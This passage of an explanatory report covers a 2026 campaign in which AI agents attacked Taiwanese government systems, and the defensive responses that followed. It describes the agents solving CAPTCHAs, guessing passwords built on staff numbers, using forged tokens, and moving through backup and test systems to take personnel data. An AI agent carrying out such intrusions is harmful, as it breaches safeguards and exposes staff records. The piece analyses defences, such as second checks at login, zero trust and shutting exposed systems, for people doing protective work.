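If a password rule based on staff numbers leaves 20 likely passwords for each person, an attacker needs at most 20 guesses per account. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹², or about 3 × 10²¹, possibilities. The portal also used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, but the agents solved them automatically.

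Requiring staff to confirm logins on a phone or with a physical key would have done the most to limit the damage from stolen passwords. This second check takes a few seconds and causes trouble when staff lose the device. It would not have closed the open directory or stopped the forged tokens, because neither depended on a stolen password. SecureWorld reports that the agents combined several of these weaknesses to take data, so fixing only one might have reduced the theft without preventing it.

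Installing updates would not have been enough to fix these weaknesses. Tenable found that no single catalogued software flaw drove the campaign. A software maker can send every customer a fix for a flaw in its program, but an organisation has to find its own mistakes, such as leaving a testing tool exposed or choosing a bad rule for passwords.

Tenable also advises organisations to review what their public sign-on pages and developer documentation reveal. Hiding some of this information could slow an agent's search, but it would also hinder developers who need the documentation. In Taiwan, the agents reviewed the sign-on system's sample software but found no confirmed way in, so better passwords and a second check at sign-in look more urgent.

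Tenable sells tools for finding such weaknesses, but its advice on detection is sensible. Because an agent's traffic looks much like that of a security test, Tenable recommends watching for patterns such as mass login attempts or the scanning of several connected systems within minutes. Unlike a model's provider, a government agency knows whether it has hired testers that week, so it can treat an unannounced "authorised test" as an attack without having to judge whether the claim of authorisation is true.

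### Warnings before the attack, and the response after it

Taiwanese officials already knew that agencies had trouble with basic security. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that an official exercise found weak encryption, poor screening of what users type into websites, and broken access controls. After an intruder used leaked login details to enter one agency's network, officials told agencies to forbid remote access by default and to add a second check where they allowed it, according to 臺中市政府政風處's *政府機關網站實兵演練揭三大弱點 VPN安全成焦點* (2025).

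In April 2026, the ministry's monthly security report, *資通安全網路月報* (數位發展部, 2026), warned more specifically that AI could now find and combine obscure flaws and idle systems that agencies had considered low priorities. It urged agencies to shift their emphasis from preventing every attack to recovering quickly. Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats* describes a similar warning that AI was making attacks cheaper and larger in scale. Fast recovery helps when an attacker destroys data or shuts down a service, but it helps less when an attacker has copied personnel records, because restoring a backup does not make them secret again.

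Some useful work was therefore under way before July. According to minutes from MODA, *第27次主管會議紀錄* (數位發展部, 2026), a joint audit of 15 major government IT contractors began on 21 May on behalf of 121 agencies, and inspectors had visited nine by the end of July. Taiwan was also testing 12 products for "zero trust", an approach in which systems keep checking a user's identity after sign-in. Zero trust addresses the weakness that let the agents move beyond the office portal.

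The same minutes record a national cybersecurity meeting on 9 July that covered threats from the most advanced AI models. The meeting was five days after the last recorded wave of the attack, but the minutes do not mention the attack, so the timing may be a coincidence.

When MODA confirmed the attack in August, it said the government had set protective guidelines and strengthened monitoring across agencies to block attacks early, according to Reuters. SecureWorld adds that agencies would share intelligence about such threats. It also reports that the ministry found the agents had used backup and test systems to reach other systems. Agencies often protect backup and test systems less carefully than the ones the public uses, even when both connect to the same network.

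An alert to all agencies, the National Information Sharing and Analysis Center's *In response to emerging AI cybersecurity threats and cybersecurity incidents* (2026), addresses this directly. A Taiwanese university reposted it on 31 August. It gave agencies one month to list exposed systems, including those in the cloud, and to deal with three groups:

- Agencies had to shut down systems and websites they no longer needed.
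- They had to move test, backup and disaster-recovery systems that should not be public onto internal networks, and switch off unnecessary services.
- They had to isolate old equipment that no longer receives security updates, or schedule its replacement.

Each agency had to report the results to its own chief information security officer. The published alert does not require agencies to make them public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many finished on time.

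These steps would remove some of the ways agents can get in, and retiring an unused website barely affects its users. But the alert does not mention predictable passwords, unsigned tokens or second checks at login. The guidelines MODA announced in August may cover them.

*資安署公布AI攻擊防護策略，企業資料庫與備份列重點* (2026) summarises advice for companies that the government's cybersecurity agency published on 21 October. The agency recommends closing services that do not need to face the internet, restricting access to administrators' pages and test sites, and using separate accounts for administration and everyday email. Companies should also keep three copies of their data on two kinds of storage, with at least one copy offline or impossible to alter, and practise restoring the data every quarter. Existing guidance for small businesses also recommends extra identity checks for important accounts and removing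 unused accounts. At least for companies, the official advice therefore covers one of the main weaknesses that the July agents exploited.

### Is better defence enough?

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that defenders can find and fix many such exposures before an agent exploits them. Dream's account of the July attack supports this, because every reported way in had a well-known remedy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar judgement about the attacks it saw in the autumn.

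According to SecureWorld, Dream says the economics of attack have changed faster than the economics of defence. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd goes further, saying the cost of a capable intrusion has collapsed while the cost of defending an organisation "hasn't moved at all". Neither gives figures. Dream also wrote, in a post that CyberScoop quotes, that a system like the one used in Taiwan takes careful work to build. The system's first attack may therefore have been expensive, but later ones could be much cheaper because the operator can reuse the software and pay mainly for computing.

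A simple calculation shows why cheap, repeated attempts are a problem even for a fairly careful organisation. Take 21 systems, the number the agents mapped, and suppose that each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious basic mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one system has one is:

1 − 0.95²¹ ≈ 66%

Halving the error rate to 2.5 per cent still leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one system has a mistake. A tireless attacker who can try every system will probably find any mistake that exists, whereas a human team might have run out of time or patience.

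If the organisation keeps its original error rate but adds a second barrier that makes nine out of ten mistakes useless to an attacker, the chance of a usable way in falls to about 10 per cent (1 − 0.995²¹). The percentages are invented, and real mistakes are not independent, since the same staff often set up several systems in the same way. But the example shows why second checks and separate networks can achieve more than asking everyone to make fewer mistakes. Shutting down unused systems also helps, because it leaves fewer places for an attacker to find a mistake.

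Amir Becker of Dream says governments must assume they are under permanent attack, according to an August editorial in the Taipei Times. Taiwan already had reason to assume this. Its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, though that total presumably includes many simple probes. AI agents could follow up more of those probes, and so may exploit weaknesses that attackers previously had no time to investigate.

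Attackers also have a speed advantage when a new flaw becomes public. According to the Zero Day Clock, a tracker cited in MODA's April report, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024. No agency can test and install every update in four hours, so even good practice cannot prevent every such attack. This limit does not apply to the weaknesses reported in Taiwan, which the agencies could have fixed at any time.

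Defenders can use the same technology, so Ford's claim that the cost of defence has not changed seems too strong. Taiwan's second official bug hunt encourages friendly hackers to use AI tools to search for flaws in high-risk government software. It opened to software vendors on 1 July, and five had signed up by the end of the month. An agency could also have AI agents test its systems every week for exposed tools and weak passwords. This would make finding problems much cheaper, but people would still have to repair old systems without interrupting the services that depend on them.
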